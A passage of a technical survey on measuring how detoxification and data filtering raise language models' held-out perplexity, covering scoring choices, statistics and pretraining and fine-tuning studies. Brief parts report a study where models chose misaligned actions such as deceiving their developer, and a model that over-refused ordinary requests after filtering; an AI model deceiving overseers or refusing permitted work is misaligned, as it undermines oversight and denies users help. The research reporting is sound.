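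Magnusson and colleagues also dealt with overlap between training and test text by removing every training document that shared a paragraph with the benchmark, ignoring very short paragraphs. The filter removed at most 2.8 percent of the documents in any of the six corpora they used. The same simple filter would work on the data for domain-adaptive training.

### Windows and context length

A model can use only a limited number of earlier tokens to predict the next one. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so researchers must split longer documents into windows. Placing the windows end to end takes the least compute, but the model predicts the first tokens of each window badly because they have almost no text before them. With overlapping windows, each window repeats part of the previous one, and the researcher counts only the new tokens.

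Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide with sample code, shows how overlap between windows changes the perplexity of GPT-2 Large on WikiText-2. Without overlap, perplexity is 19.44, close to the 19.93 that OpenAI published. When each window starts 512 tokens after the previous one, perplexity falls to 16.44. The difference is 0.17 nats per token for the same model on the same text, over three times the largest loss gap in the 2020 check on GPT-2. A detoxified model whose loss is actually 0.10 nats per token higher than the original model's would seem to have improved if someone scored it with overlap and compared it with a published figure calculated without overlap.

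Overlapping windows take more compute because the model processes the same tokens repeatedly. With a 2,048-token window that moves 512 tokens at a time, it processes most tokens four times. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), which measures perplexity on program code, uses these settings and treats the first 512 tokens of each file as context, without scoring them. In files shorter than one window, it leaves the first half unscored. Many web pages are short, so this rule would leave much of a web test set unscored.

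EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used open-source testing program, overlaps windows only at the end of a document. *LM Base Class*, also from EleutherAI, gives the example of a ten-token document and a four-token window. The harness scores the first four tokens, then the next four, and then the last two, using a full window that overlaps the previous one. Magnusson and colleagues use no overlap because it is the most efficient option.

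Current models accept inputs far longer than most web pages, so one window per page is usually enough unless memory runs out. A short window, such as 512 tokens, would not show whether fine-tuning on brief comments had made a model worse at using information from thousands of tokens earlier.

The model should also score each document separately. Hugging Face's sample code joins the whole WikiText-2 test set into one string, which lets the model use one article to predict the next. Magnusson and colleagues liken this to giving the model worked examples in its prompt, and they found preliminary evidence that joining documents makes the variation between test samples less predictable.

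An average over a whole document can also hide where two models differ. *MesaNet* (2025), which compares model architectures, therefore subtracts one model's loss from the other's at each position. This would reveal a detoxified model that puts half its probability on the end-of-text token immediately after a prompt. If the researcher splits each document into a prompt and a continuation, the loss at the first position of the continuation rises by 0.69, while the average over a thousand tokens rises by only 0.0007.

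### The start token

Many models begin each document with a special start token, from which they predict the first token of the text. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) scores 20 models both with a start token, counting from the first token of the text, and without one, counting from the second.

Whether to count the first token matters mainly for short texts. Suppose the first token has a loss of 8 nats and the others average 2.5. Counting the first token raises the average loss by 0.006 nats for a 1,000-token document and by 0.28 nats for a 20-token tweet.

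*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that developers of open models do not agree on whether to include a start token in pretraining. It is safest to include the token only if the model was trained with it, and to treat the original and changed models alike. Some tokenisers add the token automatically, in which case the scoring code must not add a second one.

### Averaging and numerical precision

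Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) testing software, can average loss in two ways. UK AISI's *Perplexity* explains that one average weights every token equally and the other weights every document equally. Suppose a test set contains a 9,000-token document with a loss of 2.0 and a 1,000-token document with a loss of 3.0. The average over tokens is 2.1, a perplexity of 8.2, while the average over documents is 2.5, a perplexity of 12.2. If detoxification adds 0.5 to the loss of the short document alone, the loss gap between the original and detoxified models is 0.05 by tokens and 0.25 by documents.

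Averaging the loss over tokens is standard and closer to what pretraining minimises, but averaging over documents is more sensitive to damage on short posts. In both cases, researchers should average the losses before taking the exponential, because a few documents with very high perplexity can dominate an average of perplexities.

The harness's "perplexity" score, as defined in EleutherAI's *Metrics*, averages the total log-probability of each document without dividing by its length. That makes sense when the model has to predict one short answer, but it gives extremely large numbers on whole web pages. Bits per byte, which the harness also calculates, is the score to use for web text.

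Rounding usually matters less. Models mostly run in 16-bit number formats to save memory. In bfloat16, a common one, representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift a token's raw score by up to 0.06 before the software turns it into a probability. These errors partly cancel over many tokens. Adding up the log-probabilities in bfloat16 causes a much larger error. If each token adds 2.4 nats, the total stops growing at 1,024, because the next representable number is 1,032 and every new sum rounds back down. Software should therefore switch to 32-bit numbers before calculating and adding the log-probabilities.

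EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* lets users choose the number format and warns that vLLM, a program for running models quickly, occasionally gives different output from Hugging Face's library. A simple test is to score the original model twice, with different batch sizes or different software. If the loss gap between the two models is no bigger than the difference between those runs, it is not evidence that the models differ. Both models also need the same compression. Otherwise, the gap between a detoxified model compressed to 4-bit numbers and an uncompressed original would include the effect of compression.

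### Different tokenisers and bits per byte

Detoxification normally leaves the tokeniser alone, so the original and changed models cut the text in the same way and their perplexities are comparable. Models from different families usually cut it differently. Suppose two of them score the same 1,000-byte passage:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss, nats per token | 2.40 | 2.90 |
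| Perplexity | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| Total loss, nats | 600 | 580 |
| Bits per byte | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Model B has the higher perplexity but predicts the passage better. Its tokens are longer, so each one is harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. Its total loss is 20 nats lower than model A's, so it assigns the passage a probability about 485 million times as high.

The repair is to divide the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. The number of bytes in the text is the usual choice. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, as in the formula that *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses:

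$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $B$ the number of bytes and $L$ the loss in nats per token. Some papers instead report byte perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the bits per byte. It is 1.82 for model A and 1.79 for model B.

Measuring loss in bits per byte also makes gaps comparable across model families. A gap of 0.05 nats per token is 0.018 bits per byte for a model that averages four bytes per token, but 0.014 for one that averages five.

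Bits per byte does not entirely remove the tokeniser's effect. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists the claim that the measure is independent of the tokeniser as its first myth, and Magnusson and colleagues explain one reason to doubt it. A model could produce the word "raining" from several different sequences of tokens, but the calculation leaves out any probability the model gives to sequences other than the one the tokeniser outputs. Magnusson and colleagues cite work that found the difference to be typically below 0.5 percent. Models A and B differ by 3.3 percent, so this would not change their order, but it could change the result of a closer comparison.

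Comparisons between languages are less reliable because the same content can take different numbers of bytes in different scripts (*Apples to Apples?*, 2026). Most Cyrillic letters take two bytes and unaccented Latin letters take one, so a Russian text can get a lower score per byte than its English translation even if the model predicts it no better. Two models scored on the same Russian text are still comparable.

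Researchers sometimes want the loss on particular words, such as the names of minority groups. Measuring this separately is useful because a few very common tokens account for most of the total loss, as Magnusson and colleagues found. But Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found that many linguistic studies had calculated word probabilities incorrectly. The problem occurs with tokenisers like GPT-2's, which attach the space to the front of the next word. The model's tokens for "gay" are also the start of "gayest", and only the next token shows whether the word has ended. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's own tokens therefore leaves out the probability that the word ends there. Over a whole document these errors cancel almost completely, so they barely affect ordinary perplexity.

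### Chat models

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers, called the chat template, show who is speaking. A web page has no such markers, so the researcher has to decide whether to add them.

Scoring the raw page without a template measures how well the model's weights still do the pretraining task. It also gives a chat model the same input as the base model it was made from. UK AISI recommends raw text because role markers distort the log-probabilities. According to EleutherAI's *Entry Points*, the harness uses no template and no system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) by default. However, almost nobody uses a chat model this way. Part of the loss gap may come from the unfamiliar format, and a little further training might remove that part.

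The alternative is to put the page in the assistant's turn, after the template and any system prompt. This measures how likely the model is, in normal use, to give that page as its reply. A good assistant seldom replies with text like part of a forum thread, so some of the rise in loss is an intended effect of training. Only the page's tokens should count towards the loss, with the template as context. The extra loss will probably be concentrated near the start, before there is enough text to identify the kind of page, so short documents will show a bigger gap than long ones.

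The user's turn is a worse place for the page. Many developers calculate the training loss only on the assistant's words, so their chat training doesn't teach the model to predict what users write.

Base models also react to the format, and Marin warns that they are sensitive to user and assistant labels. Scoring both models on raw text and with the template separates the effects. Suppose a base model's loss is 2.50 on raw text and 2.55 with the template, while the chat model's is 2.60 and 3.10. The gap between the models is then 0.10 on raw text and 0.55 with the template. Most of the larger gap comes from how the chat model responds to the format, so reporting that gap alone would greatly overstate the damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

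When the safety intervention is a system prompt, the weights do not change, and scoring raw text without the prompt would give a perplexity gap of exactly zero. The prompt therefore has to be present during scoring, and the natural comparison is the same model with a neutral prompt of the same length.

### Models without public token probabilities

Held-out perplexity requires the probability of every token in a text that the researcher supplies. Probabilities for the model's own output are not enough. Many commercial services do not provide probabilities for supplied text. In the August 2026 version of the harness, EleutherAI lists its connections to OpenAI's chat interface and to Anthropic's models as suitable only for tests on generated text. UK AISI lists only vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker as suitable providers for Inspect, and SageMaker has to run vLLM.

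Without these probabilities, outsiders cannot calculate a loss gap or verify one that the developer has published. They usually cannot get the original model either. They can still measure toxicity, benchmark accuracy and output perplexity. But a model that has become much worse at predicting African American English could score well on all three by answering fluently in standard English.

A developer could allow the check without releasing any weights by offering a completion interface, which accepts plain text. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, the harness needs this kind of interface and can then add the chat template itself.

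### How certain the gap is

A different set of web pages would have given a slightly different loss gap. To find out how different, researchers should compare the two models document by document:

$$\Delta L = \frac{\sum_d \left(\ell_d^{\,\text{original}} - \ell_d^{\,\text{changed}}\right)}{\sum_d T_d}$$

Here $\ell_d$ is the total log-probability that a model gives to document $d$, and $T_d$ is the number of tokens in it. The standard way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap. The researcher draws documents at random from the test set, putting each one back, until the sample is as large as the original set. The researcher then recalculates the gap on this sample and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results.

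Comparing the models document by document reduces the standard error because some documents are hard for any model. For example, suppose the losses on 400 documents of equal length have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the gap between the two models on each document has a standard deviation of 0.05. The paired comparison then has a standard error of 0.0025, while treating the two models' losses as independent gives 0.035. A loss gap of 0.03 is twelve standard errors from zero with pairing and less than one without it. The harness calculates standard errors by resampling documents for one model at a time, so overlapping intervals from it do not show that two models are equally good.

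Resampling single tokens would make the interval much too narrow, because tokens from the same document are not independent. If a model has become worse at predicting recipes, its loss rises throughout every recipe. Even if the correlation between the gaps on tokens in the same 1,000-token document is only 0.01, the true standard error is 3.3 times the token-level estimate.

The number of documents therefore matters as well as the number of tokens. Magnusson and colleagues scored 20 random samples of C4 at each of several sizes to see how much perplexity varied, then aimed for at least a million tokens per source and 100,000 per domain. They caution that some domains, especially books, still contain only dozens of documents. WikiText-103 has the same weakness, since its test set has only 60 articles. Joining those articles into one string also removes the boundaries needed for resampling.

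The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of documents. Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed would also change the perplexity gap, and measuring by how much requires repeated training runs.

### What a control run isolates

Even a precisely measured loss gap does not show what caused it, because almost any further training changes how well a model predicts a given text. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, models trained on educational web pages, with no safety training, became worse at predicting WikiText as training went on, while every other benchmark improved. For one pair of models, the loss on WikiText rose from 1.91 to 2.30 bits per byte.

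A control run, which repeats the procedure without the safety target, divides the gap into two parts:

$$L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{original}} = \left(L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{control}}\right) + \left(L_{\text{control}} - L_{\text{original}}\right)$$

The first part on the right is how much the safety target raises perplexity, and the second is how much the procedure raises it. Gehman and colleagues' model trained on toxic text is one such control.

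An experiment from outside detoxification shows how the division works. *zip2zip* (2025) compares ordinary continued fine-tuning with a new method that lets a model merge tokens into longer ones as it runs. On a multilingual web corpus, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model started with a byte perplexity of 1.82. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 1.86 and the new method raised it to 1.96, so fine-tuning alone accounted for a little under a third of the total rise. For a smaller model, fine-tuning left byte perplexity at 1.88 and the method raised it to 2.00. Because the effect of fine-tuning varied between models, researchers cannot reuse a control from someone else's experiment.

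A control for domain-adaptive training that uses random documents should draw them from the same corpus and match the number of tokens, the learning rate and the number of steps. Lu and colleagues' method needs a different control because they fine-tune models on synthetic text, which GPT-2 XL generates while a toxic copy of the model steers it away from toxic wording. Their control is fine-tuning on text that GPT-2 XL generates without the toxic copy. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the steering from the effect of training on a model's own writing. They measured output perplexity, so finding the side cost on human text would require scoring both fine-tuned models on held-out documents.

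If a control run on random documents raises loss by 0.08 and training on non-toxic documents raises it by 0.10, removing toxicity accounts for only 0.02 of the increase. The other 0.08 comes from the training procedure, but it still matters because users get a model that is worse by the full 0.10. The control helps identify what to change, which in this case would be the learning rate, by lowering it, or the training text, by making it more varied.

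## Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can try to prevent toxicity by deleting toxic documents before pretraining. There is then no earlier version of the model to compare with, so the developer has to train an otherwise identical model from scratch on the unfiltered text. This doubles the compute for pretraining, which is already the most compute-intensive stage of building a model. Each pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, for models of only 6.9 billion parameters. Most published comparisons therefore use small models and often only one run per setting.

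### What the two runs must share

The filtered and unfiltered models need the same architecture, tokeniser, batch size, learning rate and number of training steps, so that both use the same compute and train on the same number of tokens. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the developer has to decide what the filtered model trains on in place of the deleted text.

One solution is to repeat some of the remaining documents. *Alignment Pretraining* removed 9.3 percent of the documents with a filter for discussion of AI, then replaced them with a random sample of the others. The filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were distinct. Repeating a tenth of a corpus probably has little effect on the loss. A filter that removes most of the corpus would force many repetitions, which would then account for part of the loss gap. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead replaces deleted examples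 with other clean text, which suits a developer who has more web pages than the model can be trained on. If the filtered model trains for fewer steps, the gap includes the effect of less training.

A control run can show how much of the gap comes from having a smaller corpus. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes one for models trained on BabyLM, a deliberately small corpus in which 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences made performance slightly worse, and deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences made it worse by the same amount, so the decline came from having less text. Performance rose slightly when the researchers instead had a Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences and discarded only the few it could not clean up.

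The held-out text needs to stay unfiltered, because filtering it would hide any decline in the model's ability to predict the kinds of text that the filter removed. Welbl and colleagues trained one model only on C4 documents that scored at most 0.1 on Perspective API. Its loss on all C4 validation documents was 0.11 higher than that of an otherwise identical model trained without the filter, but only 0.02 higher on documents scoring below 0.1. Testing each model on its own validation split would be even more misleading. The filtered model's loss on the low-scoring documents was 2.32, while the unfiltered model's loss on all documents was 2.37, so filtering would seem to have improved the model.

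### Three toxicity filters on C4

That model was one of four in the 2021 study, each with 1.4 billion parameters. One was trained on all of C4, and the other three on what remained after filtering at toxicity-score thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Each was trained for 300,000 steps with 256 text sequences per step, which took about five days on 128 Google TPU cores.

| Training text | Documents kept | Loss on C4 | Loss gap on C4 | Loss on WikiText-103 | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
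|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 2.37 | 0 | 2.87 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 2.42 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 2.48 | 0.11 | 2.97 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 2.66 | 0.29 | 3.14 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The mildest filter reduced toxicity the most relative to the loss it added. It cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.28 and raised loss by 0.05 nats per token, a 5 percent rise in perplexity. Going from the 0.1 filter to the 0.05 filter, the strictest, cut that probability by only another 0.03 and added 0.18 nats. The strictest filter raised perplexity by 34 percent in total, to about the level of an unfiltered model a third the size. This last step helped more on toxic prompts, where it reduced toxicity probability from 0.56 to 0.41.

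Each filter was tested with only one model, so small differences are unreliable. In unprompted text, the model with the 0.1 filter had a slightly higher toxicity probability (0.11) than the one with the 0.2 filter (0.09). The paper also gives the unfiltered model's C4 loss as 2.40 in one place and 2.37 in another, a difference of more than half the mildest filter's loss gap.

All three thresholds are very low. A Perspective API score is a probability, so the strictest filter deletes even a document with an estimated 94 percent chance of being harmless. Welbl and colleagues note that thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 would be better for content moderators. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 0.6 percent of C4, but they did not train a model on data filtered at that level.

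Repeated training data is a possible complication. The training runs used 76.8 million sequences, and the strictest filter left 78 million documents. The model trained on the filtered corpus about once if each sequence held one document, but several times if sequences packed several short documents together. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller corpora, so repetition probably did not do serious harm.

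### Which documents the filtered models predict worse

Welbl and colleagues divided the C4 validation documents by toxicity score to find out where the loss had risen. The table shows the results for the strictest filter. The last column is each loss gap multiplied by the share of documents with those scores, which estimates how much those documents contribute to the overall gap.

| Toxicity score | Share of documents | Unfiltered model's loss | Filtered model's loss | Loss gap | Contribution to overall gap |
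|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 57% | 2.30 | 2.47 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 42% | 2.43 | 2.80 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.6% | 2.62 | 3.52 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

The contributions sum to slightly less than the measured gap of 0.29 because the published losses are rounded and the share of documents only approximates the share of tokens.

Loss rose most on the toxic documents, but they are so rare that they account for only about 2 percent of the overall gap. Nearly all of the gap comes from documents that the classifier rates as more likely harmless than toxic, and roughly a third comes from documents scoring below 0.1.

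The models seem to have become worse mainly at predicting the kinds of text that the filter removed. The smaller corpus seems to matter less, at least down to about half the original size. The 0.1 filter kept all the training documents scoring below 0.1, and the loss on such documents rose by only 0.02, even though the corpus shrank to 57 percent of its original size. The 0.05 filter removed nearly two-thirds of them, and the loss on documents in that range rose by 0.17. Below half the original size, separating the two causes would require a control run on a random 22 percent of C4, which the study doesn't include.

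The mildest filter was also more selective than the strictest. It raised the loss by 0.54 on toxic documents and by 0.03 on those scoring below 0.1, a ratio of about 18. For the strictest filter, the ratio was about 5. A developer choosing a threshold therefore needs both figures, since the overall gap doesn't measure how well the filter targets toxic text.

### Filters at higher thresholds

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested toxicity filters with thresholds nearer to those that Perspective API's documentation recommends. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources including books, code and research papers. Their toxicity filters deleted documents scoring above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Another filter deleted the least toxic documents instead. Their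 version of C4 was made without the word list, so it had more toxic text to remove.

The researchers compared these models by fine-tuning each one on a range of tasks, including 30 question-answering datasets, rather than by measuring held-out loss. Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but also made the models worse at most kinds of question answering and at recognising toxic text. Filtering for quality, by keeping documents that resemble books, Wikipedia and selected websites, improved task scores but increased toxic output. Both kinds of filter shrink the corpus, so a smaller corpus alone cannot explain why toxicity filtering lowered the scores.

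A better explanation may be that toxicity and poor writing rarely occur together. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books were the most toxic part of the Pile and also among the most useful for training. A few violent or sexual scenes can give a novel a high toxicity score, and a filter that removes whole documents then deletes the novel's good prose too.

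These results are better evidence of whether filtering hurts the model than of how much. Fine-tuning on each task may repair some of the damage from filtering, and there is no fixed way to convert a drop in question-answering accuracy into nats per token.

### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

Developers can also keep the toxic text and label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored every training sentence with the Detoxify classifier and put a good or bad marker before it. They then prompted the model with the good marker to generate text. This way, the model can learn facts and grammar from toxic sentences without reproducing their tone in normal use.

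The models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. Training on filtered text used the same number of tokens by repeating the remaining documents. Text generated without a prompt had an average Detoxify score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with markers. These averages are over single samples, so they are not comparable with expected maximum toxicity.

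The researchers measured the side cost in an unusual way. They had GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, write 4,096 short texts, and calculated how much less probable each text was under their own model:

$$D \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\ln p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n) - \ln p_{\text{model}}(x_n)\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is one of the texts and $N$ is their number. $D$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The GPT-3 term is the same for every model tested, so the difference in $D$ between two models is the difference in their average total loss on the same texts, which is closely related to the loss gap. But because GPT-3 wrote the texts, this test cannot reveal worse performance on kinds of human writing that GPT-3 rarely produced.

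In the toxicity experiment, labelling gave the lowest toxicity and the lowest divergence of the five methods that used toxicity scores. Filtering also did well there, but it had the largest side cost of all the methods in two other experiments, on personal information and code style. Labelling from the start of pretraining reduced toxicity more than introducing it only for the last half or tenth of training.

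As with attribute conditioning, a researcher should measure held-out perplexity with the good marker, here placed before every sentence. Scoring toxic pages a second time, with the bad marker before the toxic sentences, would show whether the model can still predict abuse when it is marked.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether more toxic pretraining data could make a model easier to detoxify. They trained models of about one billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, with two runs for each. They measured held-out loss on part of OpenWebText. They also used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen,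 a set of statements about minority groups.

The researchers then detoxified the models in several ways. Steering shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from a direction associated with toxicity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Detoxification after pretraining | Share of 4chan | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Held-out loss |
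|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31.2 | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 46.1 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 24.8 | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 20.1 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 20.4 | 28.3 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 14.3 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 13.3 | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 7.1 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 0% | 29.7 | 38.9 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 13.0 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

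Before detoxification, the model trained on C4 and 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. After the same detoxification treatment, it was less toxic but had a higher loss, so a fair comparison requires settings where the two models have similar toxicity or similar loss.

On that basis, the advantage for steering depends on the test. On RealToxicityPrompts, weak steering of the 4chan model reached about the same toxicity as medium steering of the clean model, with a loss 0.07 nats lower. This advantage disappears at lower toxicity. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model did much better throughout. The clearest result is for DPO, where adding 4chan data cut toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by more than half and raised the loss by 0.02 nats.

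Li and colleagues' explanation for this is that a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along the same internal direction as unrelated concepts, so steering against that direction damages those concepts too. More examples should give toxicity a direction of its own. In support of this, simple classifiers reading the activations of individual attention heads recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan. The loss figures fit the explanation less well. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model with 10 percent 4chan and by 0.28 in the clean one, whereas the explanation predicts a smaller increase in the model with 4chan data.

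Every model trained on the same amount of C4, so a loss of clean data cannot explain any harm. But models with more 4chan data also trained on more text in total, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. A check with equal token counts measured only MMLU accuracy, which ranged from 31.2 to 32.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The most relevant comparison for filtering is between the first two rows. Leaving 4chan out did not raise the loss on web text and may have lowered it by 0.02. This is compatible with the large gaps in the 2021 experiments, because the strict filters used there removed hundreds of millions of mostly harmless pages, whereas this filtering removed only text from a single extremely abusive forum.

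The study also reports held-out losses for two earlier ways of labelling pretraining text. One adds a toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. Their losses were 2.71 and 2.73, both more than 0.1 above ordinary pretraining, and they reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by no more than 3 points. Korbak and colleagues found labelling much less damaging and more effective, but they used short markers and measured the damage differently. Inserting whole phrases into the training text may explain part of the larger increase in loss here.

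### Filters for dangerous knowledge and for talk about AI

Recent work on larger models has mostly filtered for things other than toxicity and mostly measured the side effects by task scores. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the filtered text to match the total for the unfiltered model. Their stronger filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which removed 8.42 percent of the main pretraining documents. In the last 50 billion tokens, a milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged.

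The filtered models did much worse on questions about the targeted biology, and fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant papers did not fully restore the knowledge. To measure the side cost, the researchers used MMLU without its biology subjects, two tests of common sense, and LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. They saw no overall decline, but they did not report loss on held-out web text. They acknowledge that deleting so much text could change the models in ways that standard benchmarks miss. A page about food poisoning or crop disease could easily contain two listed terms, and none of the four benchmarks tests prediction of such pages. The models are public, so anyone can compare the filtered and unfiltered models' loss on held-out web text.

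O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering seems to work better against knowledge than against toxicity because specific facts occur in only a small part of the training data, so removing that part leaves the model ignorant of them. Rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and a model can produce it from words it learned in harmless contexts. If this conjecture is right, a toxicity filter would have to delete far more text for the same effect, which would also raise held-out loss more.

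*Alignment Pretraining* used models of the same size to study how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. Its test gives the model a scenario and two possible actions, one misaligned, such as deceiving the developer. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 45 percent of cases. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced this to 31 percent. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced it to 9 percent. The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the training tokens.

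The paper measures the cost with seven task benchmarks, run after all models had gone through the same chat and preference training. The average score was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.48 for the filtered one, 0.45 with synthetic documents throughout pretraining, and 0.47 with them only near the end. Some individual scores changed more than the average. With synthetic documents throughout, accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 0.66 to 0.55, while the score for following instructions stayed at 0.62.

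The researchers suggest that the decline may come from adding any new text to a corpus that its makers had tuned for several of these benchmarks. They had trained a model that could test this, using a similar amount of synthetic text about *misbehaving* AI systems, but they left it out of their main table of benchmark scores. Held-out loss would also help, because if the loss on ordinary web pages had barely changed, the benchmark decline would look more like lost benchmark tuning than a general loss of ability.

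### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes text when only a sentence or two is unwanted. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier labels each token in the corpus as medical or not. Both versions of the method leave the medical tokens out of the training loss. One keeps them in the model's input, and the other replaces them with a placeholder.

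This study measured held-out loss on medical papers, biology papers, and papers on other subjects. Biology is the most demanding test of side cost because it is so close to medicine, the target of the filtering. The researchers trained models of 521 million parameters with between 3 and 50 percent of tokens filtered. At any given loss on medical text, filtering tokens led to a lower loss on biology text than filtering whole documents did.

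Two features of the test limit what it shows about web text. All three kinds of text are academic, so the losses don't measure performance on forums, recipes or dialect. The researchers also cleaned the test texts with the same labelling method used to train the classifier, so harmless phrases that the method mislabels can be missing from both the training and the test text, as in Wang and colleagues' split by toxicity score.

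Some side costs also appeared only in behaviour. The researchers trained their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The models pretrained with token filtering did not have this problem.

It is uncertain how well the method would work for toxicity, because most of the words in an insult are harmless elsewhere, while a token such as "catheter" is medical almost wherever it occurs. Rathi and Radford make a similar point to explain why their models could still recognise medical questions, whereas earlier studies had found that toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity.

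Token filtering and document filtering both worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, hiding medical tokens raised the loss on medical text to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Document filtering raised it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute.

The side cost may also grow with model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares training on unfiltered web text with training on standard filtered versions of it, two of which kept only 28.2 and 13 percent of the tokens. A 15-million-parameter model had a lower loss with most of the filters, even after 100 billion tokens of training. For larger models, the unfiltered text overtook the filtered versions, and this happened earlier as model size increased. At one billion parameters, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss. These filters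 select for quality, not low toxicity, but a toxicity filter that deletes much of the corpus could follow the same pattern. A small loss gap in a small trial model is therefore weak evidence that the same filter will produce a small gap in a large one.

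## Fine-tuning and preference training

A developer who already has a finished model can detoxify it with a little more training, which takes far less compute than pretraining again on filtered text. The side cost is also easy to measure, because the original model is available for comparison and the new one is an ordinary set of weights that can be scored without a marker or steering rule.

### Further training at five model sizes

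Wang and colleagues ran the broadest experiment of this kind, on five models that differed mainly in size. Each model received two kinds of domain-adaptive training in separate runs. One used 150,000 filtered web documents, chosen as in the 2020 check on GPT-2. For the other, each model wrote its own training text:

1. The model writes 100,000 documents without a prompt.
2. Perspective API scores them. The researchers keep the least toxic quarter and cut each document in half.
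3. The model writes four new continuations of each first half, which gives another 100,000 documents.
4. The researchers keep the least toxic half of these and train the model on them.

The table gives expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and perplexity on the pretraining validation split after three passes through the training text. The loss gaps are calculated from the published perplexities.

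| Parameters | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, web text | Toxicity, own text | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, own text | Loss gap, web text | Loss gap, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 | 0.012 | 0.096 |
| 357 million | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 | 0.011 | 0.088 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 | 0.021 | 0.095 |
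| 8.3 billion | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 | 0.033 | 0.125 |
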